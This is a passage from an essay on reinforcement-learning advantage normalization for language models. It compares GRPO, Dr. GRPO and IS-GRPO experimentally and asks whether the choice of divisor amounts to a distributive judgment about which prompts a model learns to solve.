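On this account, GRPO is a faster way to raise average accuracy, and the extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts is a by-product. The proof for ordinary GRPO assumes a simplified model with exact gradients, one correct answer per question and gradients that are orthogonal between prompts. Under that last assumption, improving accuracy on one prompt has no effect on another, so there is no trade-off between prompts. The curvature and distributive accounts are therefore compatible, but they apply under different conditions. Ge and colleagues' own measurements show that gradients become coupled between prompts as training proceeds.

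Their experiments include a control that Bay and Yearick's simulation lacks. Besides GRPO and the mean-centred scheme, they tested dividing by the standard deviation of the whole minibatch, which rescales every prompt equally. If GRPO did better only because it took larger steps, this version should match it. On GSM8K, GRPO beat both alternatives with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. All the methods performed alike for the first 100 iterations, but by iteration 300 GRPO led the mean-centred scheme by about 3 points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones. The lead then narrowed but did not disappear. With a seven-billion-parameter model and a training set it could already mostly solve, the final differences between the three versions were within the variation between seeds.

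GRPO's lead over the batch-wide divisor conflicts with *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, which found that the batch-wide divisor did better. In a second test, Liu and colleagues removed the standard deviation from the batch-wide version. This helped on easy data, where nearly all the rewards soon became equal, and made little difference on hard data. Because the batch-wide divisor is the same for every prompt in a batch, removing it doesn't change the prompts' relative weights, so the benefit must have come from avoiding oversized updates.

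The evidence on GRPO's divisor is thus mixed even on which version is better. This is less surprising given that, in the calculation for separate prompts, dividing by the standard deviation with eight answers moved the harder prompt only from 0.12 to 0.14.

Ge and colleagues also propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that separates the numerical benefit from the weights. It keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ but draws each prompt with a probability proportional to $\sigma_i$. The expected update is then

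$$\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}\cdot\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_i}{2\sigma_i} = \frac{1}{2\sum_j \sigma_j}\sum_i \nabla_\theta\, p_i$$

The standard deviations cancel, so every prompt has the same weight. For example, a prompt with a success rate of 0.05 is sampled 44% as often as one with a rate of 0.5, but each visit counts 2.3 times as much. IS-GRPO therefore has the same implied objective as Dr. GRPO. In the 7B-parameter run on largely solved problems, IS-GRPO kept a small lead over the mean-centred scheme, most visibly early in training.

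### Whether "judgment" is the right word

A judgment usually involves a reason that somebody held. By that standard, GRPO's weights were not a distributive judgment when engineers adopted them, since the engineers cited noise and stability. MaxRL and Power $\alpha$ come closer because their designers wanted more emphasis on hard prompts, but they did so to produce more capable models, not to treat prompts or people fairly.

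But a decision can distribute benefits whatever its motive. Suppose a clinic takes bookings only by telephone during office hours because this simplifies staffing. The rule favours patients who can make calls at work, though at first this may be an oversight. Once the managers know about the effect and could offer online booking at little cost, keeping the rule is a decision about who gets appointments.

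An advantage formula is in a similar position when it changes which prompts the model ends up solving, the developer can foresee this, and a workable alternative exists. The last two conditions now hold for GRPO, since Davis and Recht's derivation is public and changing the divisor takes a line of code. Numerical convenience is also a weaker justification than it was, because IS-GRPO keeps the normalized steps without the unequal weights.

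The formula's effect on the trained model depends on the run. If learning one prompt barely interferes with learning others, and training continues until the model solves nearly all of them, the weights affect only the order of learning, and "judgment" is too strong a word. In a short run with eight answers per prompt, the effect of GRPO's divisor is hard to distinguish from a change of random seed, so the word is too strong there too. It fits better when a developer divides by the mean in large groups, trains for a long time, or uses a model too small for its training set.

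Even then, a scheme that improves every prompt more than its rivals requires no distributive judgment, because any welfare function that increases with pass rates would rank it highest. A judgment is needed when the measures rank the schemes differently, as they did for the software-engineering model. Dr. GRPO produced the largest shared improvement, while Power $\alpha$ preserved more of the model's ability to solve the hardest tasks. The training data alone could not determine which was worth more.
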